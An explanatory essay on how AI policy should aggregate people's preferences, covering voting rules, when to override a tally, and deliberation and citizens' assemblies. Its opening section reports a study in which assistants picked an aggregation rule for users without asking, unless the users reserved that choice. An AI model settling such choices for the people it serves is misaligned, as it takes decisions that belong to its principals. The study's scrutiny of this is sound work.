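People increasingly ask AI assistants to settle group decisions, and often give them everyone's preferences without naming a rule. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what happens then. Two users rate five options, and the assistant has to recommend one. In one case the ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
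| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The sum chooses C and maximin chooses D. Du built 1,200 cases where these two rules disagree, half from random numbers and half from real film ratings, and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The prompt either left open who should choose the rule, reserved that choice for the users, or gave it to the model.

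| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an option when the prompt left the choice open | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| When users kept the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| When users handed it over | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matched the sum, choice left open, random ratings | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Matched the sum, choice left open, film ratings | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
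| Changed its recommendation when asked again | 8.0% | 20.4% | 10.0% |

Unless users reserved the choice of approach for themselves, the models nearly always made it without asking. Some mentioned a goal, such as maximising total satisfaction, but gave users no chance to object before recommending an option. When users did reserve the choice, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked which one to use. They still recommended an option in 83% to 100% of cases where both users had the same favourite, so they weren't just being unhelpful.

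The models also don't apply one rule consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always matched the sum on random ratings, but only a little over half the time on film ratings. A match doesn't show that the model calculated a sum. The rates may also differ elsewhere, because Du tested single requests with explicit numbers, and two people choosing a film is a far simpler problem than 1,000 people judging an assistant's moral stance.

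It is safer for an analyst to ask an assistant for the winner under a named rule, or under every rule on the list, than to ask for "the group's preference". When Du told the models which of the two rules to use, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials.

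## When is it right to override the aggregate?

Suppose the company that surveyed the panel of 100 committed to using the average before it saw any answers. Refusal then wins, by 512 points to 482 for permission with limits. If the managers still permit the requests with limits, their decision is an *override*, which is a decision to act against an aggregate result, made for a stated reason by someone with the authority to do so.

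The managers could reach the same policy without overriding the result. They could argue that the Borda count suits the survey's purpose better than the average, which is a dispute about what the panel chose, or they could find an error. If three of the 29 people who rated refusal at 10 had read the scale backwards, correcting their answers would give limits 494 points and refusal 482. Overriding is a bigger step because the managers accept that the tally is accurate and that the panel chose refusal, but adopt a different policy.

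Some power to override the aggregate seems necessary. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) imagines someone who wants an AI system to adopt a particular ethical view and kills everybody who holds a different one. A system that follows the combined values of everyone alive would then adopt the killer's view, even if it tallied those values correctly. Baum argues that the standard for judging such manipulation can't come from the aggregate, because the standard helps determine what the aggregate is. People who override an aggregate usually appeal to rights, preferences that don't deserve to count, effects that respondents couldn't see, or factual mistakes.

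### Rights that a majority can't remove

Rights limit what a majority can decide, however large it is. If 90 of the 100 panellists wanted the assistant to refuse all help to members of one religion, most people would think the company wrong to comply, and they would still think so if the figure rose to 95.

The case for overriding the aggregate is strongest when the result would violate rights that voting relies on. A tally has authority partly because everyone had an equal say, so it is a poor reason to take that say away from anyone. The legal scholar John Hart Ely defended American judicial review on similar grounds in 1980, arguing that courts should mainly keep the democratic process open and fair.

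Jeremy Waldron objected in 2006 that people disagree about rights as sincerely as they disagree about anything else. Someone has to decide whether free expression covers hate speech, and a court of nine judges also decides by vote. Waldron concluded that elected legislatures usually have the better claim to settle such disputes, at least in societies that take rights seriously. Even if rights are real, appealing to one leaves open who should interpret it. The objection is stronger against a company than against a court, because the public has no part in choosing a company's managers.

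In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that even a unanimous preference can conflict with a very modest set of rights. His example involves two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

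| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, that is Prude's own business. So "nobody" beats "Prude".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, that is Lewd's own business. So "Lewd" beats "nobody".
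3. Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. So, by the weak Pareto condition, "Prude" beats "Lewd".

Each option loses to another, so none is acceptable. Sen proved more generally that if people may hold any preferences, no rule that respects unanimity and gives even two people the final say over one pair of options each can always leave some option unbeaten.

Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes least. Prude therefore has a reason to give up his right and read it if Lewd agrees not to. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it. Sen answered that somebody would have to enforce the bargain by checking what two adults read in private, which seems at odds with protecting liberty.

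Robert Nozick proposed keeping rights out of the collective ranking. People exercise their rights first, and society then chooses among the remaining options. Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it. Both would still prefer another outcome, but they reached this one through their own choices, without a rule imposing it on them.

Sen himself responded by questioning unanimity. Both men would rather the prude read the book than the lewd man, because each wants to interfere with the other's reading. A person who values liberty might not want such a preference to count, even if it is their own.

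For someone running a survey, Nozick's approach of excluding matters of individual right before the vote is the most practical. In Kevin Baum and Slavkovik's example, a person blocks nude pictures on their own phone, and the survey shouldn't ask others to vote on that choice. Leaving the question out is also more honest than asking it and then ignoring the answers. But Sen's argument shows that protecting a right can mean rejecting an option that everyone prefers, so a policy can have unanimous support and still conflict with a right.

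### Preferences that arguably shouldn't count

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi thought that some preferences deserve no weight, including those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In a 1977 essay he argued that we consider other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another.

In 1986, Robert Goodin described two ways of "laundering preferences." An input filter removes certain preferences before the count, while an output filter, such as a constitutional right, blocks certain results afterward. One argument for filtering inputs is that a public body arguably insults a minority just by counting how many citizens want that minority humiliated, even if the constitution then blocks the result.

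Other utilitarians see no need to filter out malicious preferences before aggregating. The victims of malice usually lose far more than the malicious gain, so counting every preference normally goes against the malicious. J. J. C. Smart went further, imagining a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes that others are in torment and enjoys the thought. He judged this universe better than an empty one because the pleasure harms nobody. The argument about victims' losses is weaker when a large majority mildly dislikes a small group, since enough mild preferences can outweigh a few serious losses.

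Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider filter that would exclude *external* preferences, about what other people should have or do, and keep only *personal* ones, about what one wants for oneself. He had in mind white voters who wanted segregated law schools, and argued that counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. H. L. A. Hart replied that it doesn't. If a non-swimmer supports a public pool for the sake of swimmers, counting that support counts the non-swimmer once, and ignoring it leaves the non-swimmer out.

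A survey on a moral question couldn't use Dworkin's filter, because almost every answer is about what other people may do. The filter would remove the answers of all 29 panellists who rate permission at 0, and of most people who disagree with them. Adler's screen for moral preferences does the opposite and excludes self-interest. So only a narrow filter like Harsanyi's suits a moral survey.

Even a narrow filter gives whoever applies it a lot of power. If an analyst decided that five of the 29 had rated out of contempt for the people who make these requests, and dropped their answers, limits would beat refusal by 467 to 462, and the company could announce that it had followed the panel. The analyst would need evidence of motive, such as a written reason, because the rating alone doesn't show it. Excluding answers on these grounds effectively overrides the panel, and the company should publish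 the totals with and without those answers.

Filtering may also be unnecessary. In CoVal, the dataset built from OpenAI's survey, one criterion for responses to the manager who didn't want to hire women was that they should comply despite the motive, as long as the advice was legal. Hitzig and colleagues report that this criterion's average rating was negative, so the participants rejected the demeaning option without being filtered.

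### Unseen effects and false beliefs

People who judge one answer at a time can't see what happens when a system gives millions of them. Suppose a political message tailored to its reader changes one mind in a thousand. Someone who ranks a single message would see nothing wrong with it, but a campaign that sent ten million could change 10,000 votes. The people who lose as a result aren't in the conversation and probably weren't surveyed.

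Refusals can also have cumulative effects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to avoid topics in ways that, repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life. Anyone who overrides a survey because the policy it favors has unseen effects should therefore estimate the effects of the alternative too. Where possible, they should also describe the unseen effects to the respondents and ask again. If people still want the policy once they know about the risk, the company has to argue that they weighed the risk wrongly, which is much harder to establish than that they overlooked it.

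A factual mistake differs from a misread scale because the ballot correctly records what the person wants, even though the belief behind it is wrong. Suppose 15 of the 20 panellists who narrowly prefer limits to refusal doubt that the assistant can apply limits reliably, and tests show that it can. They rated limits at 7. If learning this raised their ratings to 10, limits would beat refusal by 527 to 512. If it raised them to 9, the two would tie, and if it raised them to 8, refusal would still win. The company can't tell from the original answers which of these would happen.

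A long tradition in ethics supports correcting for ignorance. Adler describes Roderick Firth's proposal that "right" means what an ideal observer would approve of. This observer knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. On this view, respecting someone's moral judgement means respecting what they would think if they knew the facts. But nobody can consult an ideal observer, and a manager who predicts what informed people would want is likely to predict that they would agree with the manager. Some philosophers assume that ideal observers would all agree with each other, but Adler treats this as an open question. If they wouldn't, people could still disagree about what is right after everybody had the facts.

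### The Moral Machine and the German rule

The best-known clash between a public tally and an official rule concerns the Moral Machine, the online experiment about driverless cars. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the website in 2016, and its visitors faced choices such as hitting two elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing a child. The dilemmas varied nine things:

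- whether the car stayed on course or swerved;
- whether it spared passengers or pedestrians;
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally;
- how many would die;
- whether they were humans or pets;
- their age, sex, fitness and social status.

Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results in *Nature* in 2018, using 39.6 million decisions made in ten languages across 233 countries and territories. Because the website mixed the features at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so when the two sides differed in age, participants saved the young roughly three times in four.

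The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their average answers and found three clusters. The Western one contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one contained most of Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, so a worldwide average would overstate it for some countries and understate it for others.

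In June 2017, a commission appointed by the German transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. The commission agreed with the public that human life comes before animals and property, but disagreed that age should matter. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction between victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In 2021, Germany wrote the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics into its road traffic law.

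There are good arguments for following the public here. Cars will share the roads with the people who answered, and people may not accept vehicles that offend their moral sense. Age also differs from sex or race in a way that matters, since everyone who is old was once young, and saving a child usually saves more years of life. Awad and colleagues warned that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face strong public anger the first time a car sacrifices a child, though they didn't claim that governments must obey the survey.

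One argument against deferring to the aggregate is that the visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and university-educated. They also favoured the fit over the unfit and people of high status over the homeless, and they spared dogs more often than criminals. Anyone who says that the age preference binds governments because so many people share it has to explain why these other preferences don't. The German commission could also appeal to human dignity. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court had struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, because treating the passengers as a means of saving others violated their dignity.

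Another problem is that the website made people choose a victim without offering the option of treating everyone alike. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a 2020 study, most people took it, for age as well as for sex and status. If that result holds up, the German rule may be closer to public opinion than the 39.6 million decisions suggest, and there may be little to override. The two results don't contradict each other, because someone could believe in equal treatment and still prefer to save the child when equal treatment isn't an option.

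The commission reported 16 months before the *Nature* paper came out, so Rule 9 was a limit set in advance. This counts in its favour, because nobody could have written it to override a result they disliked. On balance the rule seems justified for age, though the weakness of the survey as evidence supports it better than the claim that any use of age violates dignity. Doctors in many countries consider age when they allocate scarce organs, and few people find that outrageous.

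### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI's 2025 survey of about 1,000 people is a clearer case, because the company collected the public's views before deciding what to do about them. To compare those views with its Model Spec, the company had participants rank answers to prompts that researchers had written around passages of the Spec where reasonable people might differ. Participants didn't read the Spec itself.

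OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is less informative than it looks. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore be with earlier raters rather than with the Spec. The Spec is also vague in places, and another model might have interpreted it differently.

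The researchers used two methods to turn the gaps into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The second method was slower, but the researcher noticed more. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method did not produce.

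In an internal review, OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks the survey couldn't show. The company adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. Two secondary accounts identify the main ones. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, one adopted change clarified that the assistant may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, party or politician, provided it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share wanted erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI adopted neither proposal. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, names the same two proposals and gives the same reasons for not adopting them. Neither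 account mentions a proposal about pseudoscience.

| Proposal | Decision in August 2025 | Stated reason | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the subject | Adopted | Clarifies the existing rule | No reported reversal |
| Political content tailored to its audience | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale individual targeting | No reported change |
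| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work | Still restricted, with no launch date |

The refusal to tailor political content is a good example of an override based on an effect that participants couldn't see. Tailoring could harm an election, but the harm grows with the number of messages, and nobody could detect it in the single answers that participants ranked. However, OpenAI designed the survey that hid this effect, and it could have described the risk to the same people and asked them again.

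OpenAI's position appears to have held since. Its 2025 Spec commits the company to not letting its models be used for targeted or scaled manipulation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version in October 2026 that reorganised the document around five values. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red line" principles, which include that commitment, unchanged. In one of the new version's examples, a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model shouldn't quietly slant its answer to suit them. Users can still explicitly request a particular perspective, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Infobae's summary of the new version's change log doesn't mention erotica or tailored political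 content.

OpenAI agreed with the participants in principle about erotica, and its only objection was that it wasn't ready. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, planned for that December. The date slipped, even though the company introduced a system in January 2026 to estimate whether a user is a minor (The Hans India, *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*). In March the company said it had higher priorities. Later that month, according to Blaze Media's *Sexting with chatbots is too far, OpenAI decides* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed that it first wanted long-term research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. Insiders mentioned worried staff and investors and a small commercial benefit. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*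 (2026) found the restrictions still in place in September.

Caution about emotional dependence is reasonable, and participants weren't asked to consider dependence when they ranked the answers. But OpenAI's reasons for deferring changed over time, from safeguards to priorities to missing evidence. It never said what evidence would be enough or when it would reconsider, so the deferral has become hard to tell apart from a rejection.

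### Does overriding make consultation decorative?

A critic could say that a company has no reason to consult the public if it follows their views only when it already agrees with them. OpenAI's exercise gives this criticism some support. The adopted change on political content clarified an existing rule, while the two proposals that would have changed what the assistant does were not adopted. OpenAI also says that changes are less likely to succeed the higher they reach in the Spec's hierarchy of rules.

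Overall agreement between a company's policy and public opinion is a bad measure of the public's influence. Suppose a company consults the public on 100 questions and already agrees with it on 80. If the company adopts the public's view on two of the other 20, it can truthfully say that its policy matches public opinion on 82 questions, but the consultation changed only a tenth of the policies it could have changed. A company that wants people to believe its consultation matters should publish the share of disagreements in which it adopted the public's view.

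The usual reply to the critic is that a company can publish the tally, the decision and the reasons separately. The company then has to answer for an override, since anyone can see what the public wanted and judge whether the reason is good enough. Journalists can ask about it, competitors can offer what the company refused, and the company can't later claim public support for a policy the public opposed. A survey can be worth running even if its sponsor keeps the final say, because the sponsor can still learn from the result.

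OpenAI did part of this by releasing the dataset and giving its reasons for declining proposals, which is more than most companies do. But its researchers inferred the proposals from how participants ranked answers to particular prompts and, as OpenAI acknowledges, never asked participants about the finished proposals. "A large share" wanted erotica, but nobody voted on a rule about it, so outsiders can't tell how big a majority the company declined to follow. A short, inexpensive second survey would have fixed this.

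Publication also does little if nobody can act on what is published. If a company explains every refusal and never gives way, its consultation is transparent but doesn't affect its decisions. Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on who decides and what happens when someone objects.

### Who decides, on what evidence, and with what appeal

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes and that a broad group of staff from different functions approves the final text. This brings in a lot of expertise, but it also means that the company judges objections to its own rules, and it has a financial interest in some of the answers. Baum warns more generally that a system's authorised designers are well placed to manipulate the values it follows, for instance by deciding who counts or by asking loaded questions, and a power to override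 would give them another way to do it.

A sensible starting point is that whoever wants to depart from the result should carry the burden of proof, since the respondents have already done what was asked of them. What has to be proved depends on the ground:

| Ground | What the decision-maker should show | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A right | Whose right it is, and how the result would violate it | Keep the question off the ballot |
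| An excluded preference | Evidence of the motive, and the totals with and without the answers | Ask for reasons |
| An unseen effect | How the harm would happen, its likely size, and the harm of the alternative | Describe the effect and ask again |
| A factual mistake | That respondents held the belief, that it is false, and that it affected their answers | Give the facts and ask again |

Overriding the aggregate should require a stronger justification when the majority is large and stable under different rules. On the panel of 100, refusal wins only under averaging, so the managers would need much less justification for choosing limits than if refusal had won under all seven rules.

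Whether to override the aggregate should also depend on how easily people can escape the decision. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which nobody outside the company can switch off, from defaults, which users and developers can change. If OpenAI overrides the public, a dissatisfied user can change a default with one instruction, but can only escape a hard rule by switching to another company's product. However, being able to opt out helps only the user, and would not help people whose election had been affected by a flood of tailored messages.

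If a survey endorses a policy that might cause irreversible harm, waiting for proof before overriding the result can be dangerous. A company should be able to override it on weaker evidence for a fixed period, provided it gathers better evidence before the period ends.

An appeal should go to someone other than the person who made the decision. Meta, which owns Facebook, has funded an Oversight Board since 2020 that can reverse its decisions on individual posts. The board can only recommend changes to general policy, but Meta has to respond publicly. A similar body could hear complaints about overrides, but it would be a limited check if it depended on the company for money and couldn't bind it on policy. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and deliberate, would have a stronger claim to speak for the public.

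An expiry date is simpler, and any company could adopt one now. Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets a legislature declare that a law applies despite certain Charter rights, but the declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. A company could likewise set an expiry date for each override and state what evidence would change its mind. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to allow erotica by a set date or explain again, in public, why it wouldn't.

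## When does deliberation serve better than a majority vote?

In head-to-head votes, the panel of 100 prefers full permission to each alternative by 51 to 49. The company could adopt that policy now, or it could pay the panellists to meet for a weekend, question experts, hear one another's reasons and then vote. *Deliberation* is structured discussion like this, in which people exchange information and reasons before or instead of voting.

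*Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) adds that the discussion should be substantive, balanced and civil. Deliberation in this sense needn't end in agreement, and it usually doesn't. Very few organisations take every decision by consensus (the Quakers are the standard example of one that does), so in practice the choice is between voting immediately and deliberating before the vote.

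### What discussion can change

Discussion can correct factual beliefs, such as some panellists' doubts about whether the assistant can apply limits reliably. Correcting them can't resolve a moral disagreement, but it shows how much of the original split was moral.

Discussion can also make a group less accurate. Condorcet's *jury theorem* concerns yes-or-no questions that have a right answer. If 11 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right 75% of the time. If discussion raises each person's chance to 70% and they still judge independently, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if they all follow the same confident speaker, the group is right only 70% of the time, less than the 75% it would have reached without discussion.

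People also learn why others disagree with them, and this can produce options that weren't on the ballot. A voting rule can only choose among policies that someone has already proposed. Suppose the 29 who abhor full permission care only about requests that could hurt somebody outside the conversation, while the 51 dislike limits mainly because the limits are vague. Someone then proposes permitting everything except requests aimed at a particular third person. If the 51 rate this policy 7, the 29 rate it 6 and the 20 rate it 8, it averages 6.91 and wins under all seven of the rules that had split three ways. These figures are invented, and many disputes have no such solution.

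### Majority cycles and single-peaked preferences

Discussion may also change how people's rankings fit together. Here three people's views on the same policies form one of Condorcet's cycles:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Full permission | Limits | Refusal |
| Eli | Limits | Refusal | Full permission |
| Farah | Refusal | Full permission | Limits |

Farah would rather the assistant refused, but thinks that if it helps at all, it should help properly. Each policy loses to another by two votes to one. Refusal beats full permission, limits beat refusal, and full permission beats limits.

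In a cycle like this, whoever sets the order of voting can choose the winner, because the option left out of the first vote beats the winner of that vote. Refusal wins if the first vote is between full permission and limits, full permission wins if it is between limits and refusal, and limits wins if it is between refusal and full permission.

These rankings aren't single-peaked, because no line orders the policies so that each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite. On a line from most to least permissive, Dana's preference falls steadily and Eli's peaks in the middle, but Farah's dips in the middle, at limits. No other line works either, because the middle option of three would have to be nobody's last choice, and each policy here is somebody's last choice.

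Now suppose that Farah still wants refusal most but comes to prefer limits to full permission. Limits then beat full permission with the votes of Eli and Farah, and beat refusal with the votes of Dana and Eli. Refusal beats full permission, so the majority ranking is limits, refusal, full permission. The cycle is gone, although all three people have kept their first choices.

The three rankings are now single-peaked, so Duncan Black's result applies and majorities can't form a cycle. For any odd number of people, $n$, the proof is short:

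1. Arrange the people by their favourite option, from left to right, and call the middle person's favourite $m$.
2. Compare $m$ with any option to its left. The middle person prefers $m$, and so does everyone whose favourite is at $m$ or further right, because the other option is further from their favourite in the same direction. That makes at least $(n+1)/2$ people, which is a majority.
3. The same argument applies to options on the right, so $m$ beats every rival.
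4. Remove $m$. The remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so repeating the argument gives the whole ranking, with no cycle.

Miller (1992) argued that discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences. *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (Dryzek and List, 2003) used this idea to reconcile the two traditions in its title, which many theorists had thought opposed. Arrow's theorem and related results show that no aggregation rule works well for every possible profile of preferences. If deliberation makes the troublesome profiles less likely, these results are a reason to deliberate before voting rather than to give up on democracy.

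In List's account of how this might happen, people first agree on which dimension the dispute is about, then on where each option lies along it, and finally find their own place on it. In a discussion of energy, for example, they might see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, and learn that gas falls between coal and wind on both. They can still disagree completely about which to build. List calls agreement about the dimension a *meta-consensus*.

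Many moral questions don't reduce to one dimension. Farah's ranking is coherent, since half an answer can be worse than either a full one or none. A group that pushed everybody onto a line from permissive to strict would remove the cycle by discarding Farah's point. List replies that weaker patterns also prevent cycles. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that, roughly, cycles can't occur if every set of three options contains one that nobody ranks top, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks bottom.

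Cycles are also rarer than the theory might suggest. They are most likely when all possible rankings are equally common. With most plausible departures from that, even slight ones, the chance of a cycle falls towards zero as the electorate grows. The panel of 100 already has single-peaked preferences, and the rules still give different results for it. Preventing cycles is therefore a benefit of deliberation, but seldom a decisive reason to choose it.

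Discussion can even create cycles. In the computer simulations in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021), this tended to happen when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

### What deliberative polls found

The best evidence on real people comes from *deliberative polls*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring about 130 to 350 of them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts, and then answer the interview questions again.

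List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, analysed nine of these polls, which had asked people to rank options on 13 issues. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. For Dana, Eli and Farah, this share is two thirds. On average it rose by 10 percentage points, but the increase depended heavily on how familiar the issue was:

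| Issues | Share fitting one line beforehand | Average change, in points | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven little-discussed issues | 48.6% | +14.1 | +20.9 | +13.3 |
| Three in between | 30.8% | +11.6 | +13.0 | +10.3 |
| Three widely discussed issues | 75.1% | −0.6 | +8.1 | −10.6 |

The last two columns split participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end, and cover the ten issues on which the polls asked enough of these questions. The larger increase among the better informed suggests that people weren't just copying politicians they liked. Average scores on the factual questions rose by about 22 points out of 100.

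The bottom row, on widely discussed issues, matters most for moral disputes. These issues were the British monarchy, an Australian referendum on becoming a republic, and the future of an airport in New Haven, Connecticut. List and colleagues expected little change on them because everyday debate should already have organised people's views. But with three options, at least 67% of strict rankings always fit some line, so the starting level of 75% is only about a quarter of the way from the minimum to complete fit. The little-discussed issues, with four options and a minimum of 33%, started almost as far along, so the widely discussed ones had about as much room to improve. Entrenched opinions seem a better explanation for the small change, and opinions on abortion or discrimination are probably more entrenched than those on an airport.

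Nine of the 13 issues also concerned electricity supply in Texas, so the average is better evidence about technical planning than about ethics. Agreement on first choices rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average. People did change their minds, though, since the head-to-head winner was different after the weekend on eight of the 13 issues.

### Polarisation, conformity and unequal influence

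Ordinary discussion can push people towards extremes. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, describes how groups regularly move further in the direction they already leaned. People who mildly favour gun control, for example, tend to favour it strongly after talking to one another. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* illustrates the size of the shift with a forecast on a scale from 0 to 8. A group whose median is 6 before discussion will usually settle on 7, and one that starts at 3 will usually settle on 2.

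Sunstein gives two explanations. A group that leans one way will hear more arguments for that side, so even open-minded members have good reason to move towards it. People also care what others think of them. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people had to say which of three lines matched the length of another. They made mistakes less than 1% of the time on their own, but 36.8% of the time when the rest of the group, who were secretly working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer. Nobody in those groups offered an argument, so the experiments show how strong conformity can be but not how often it occurs in a reasoned discussion. Conformity might be stronger on moral questions, because a doubter can't check the answer by measuring.

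Sunstein acknowledges that Fishkin's groups don't polarise systematically, and credits the briefing materials, which supply arguments that like-minded members wouldn't have raised. Mixed membership probably helps too. More broadly, *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 80 papers, of which about half reported more polarisation after deliberation and about half reported less.

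Their own data help explain the split. They studied two online deliberative polls run with Meta, one with 6,342 participants on rules for virtual worlds and one with 1,529 on rules for generative AI. The organisers randomly assigned people either to deliberate or just to answer the survey twice. Opinions consistently moved closer together among those who only answered the survey, while disagreement among those who deliberated fell on some questions and rose on others.

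Goyal and colleagues also measured whether people changed places. Suppose four people rate a policy 1, 3, 7 and 9. If each moves halfway to the average, they end at 3, 4, 6 and 7. If they end at 6, 3, 7 and 4 instead, the spread is the same, but the person who started as the strongest opponent now ranks above the person who started as the strongest supporter. *Kendall's rank correlation* captures the difference:

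$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The measure is 1 if everyone moves halfway to the average and 0 after the reshuffle, when three of the six pairs have swapped. Deliberation lowered it on 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in the other, compared with just repeating the survey. This counts against the idea that participants only move closer together or further apart while keeping the same order. It doesn't prove that they reasoned well, because confusion would also reshuffle them. The people who only answered the survey also received no briefing papers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of talking from that of reading.

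Researchers used a language model to code 6,232 statements from a third event, which had 617 participants at American colleges. Groups moved towards the positions their members had voiced, and moved further when speakers gave examples and justifications. Whether an argument was new to the group made no comparable difference. These are correlations, but they suggest that a moderator should ask for reasons more often than for further points.

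Critics also worry that confident, educated people will dominate. That is a reasonable fear in everyday groups, but good design can reduce it. The online polls gave each speaker at most 45 seconds before the next person in a visible queue took over. In deliberative polls generally, groups haven't regularly moved towards the views of their male, richer or better-educated members. However, people who stay away because they can't find childcare or expect to feel out of place have no influence, and a moderator can't help them.

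### Two citizens' assemblies

The best-known assembly of randomly chosen citizens considered the moral question of abortion in Ireland. Since 1983, the country's constitution had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in almost all cases. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, met for five weekends. They heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists, campaigners on both sides and women affected by the law, and then voted by secret ballot.

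Of the members who voted, 87% wanted to change the clause, and 64% thought abortion should be lawful for any reason, though most of those wanted a time limit. A parliamentary committee then examined the question, and the government called a referendum. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved replacing the clause with one that let parliament regulate abortion.

The assembly's members voted on what the law should allow, while the public voted on whether parliament could decide. The closeness of the two results, 64% and 66.4%, therefore doesn't prove that the assembly spoke for the country, although people often cite it as proof. Polls had shown majority support for loosening the ban before the assembly first met, so the assembly didn't create that majority. It more plausibly gave politicians, who had avoided the subject for decades, a detailed proposal and a reason to act on it. The members'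 vote wasn't binding, and opponents could campaign and vote against the change.

Snohomish County, in Washington State, tried the method on AI policy in spring 2026. The organisers invited thousands of residents and chose 29 of those who replied, so that the group matched the county's population. Each received $500. Over three weekends they questioned experts, examined the AI tools the county already used and acted out scenarios, such as a 911 caller struggling with an automated operator. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, they produced 35 recommendations on topics including transparency, privacy and human oversight. County councillors said they would consider making the recommendations law.

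Members agreed easily that they didn't want to talk to a robot on the phone. They disagreed about whether county staff should have to disclose when they use AI to write emails or stop using it for emails altogether. One group proposed that the county drop any system with an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit nearer 5%. A number like this is easy to compromise on, but the midpoint may suit neither a billing system nor an emergency line.

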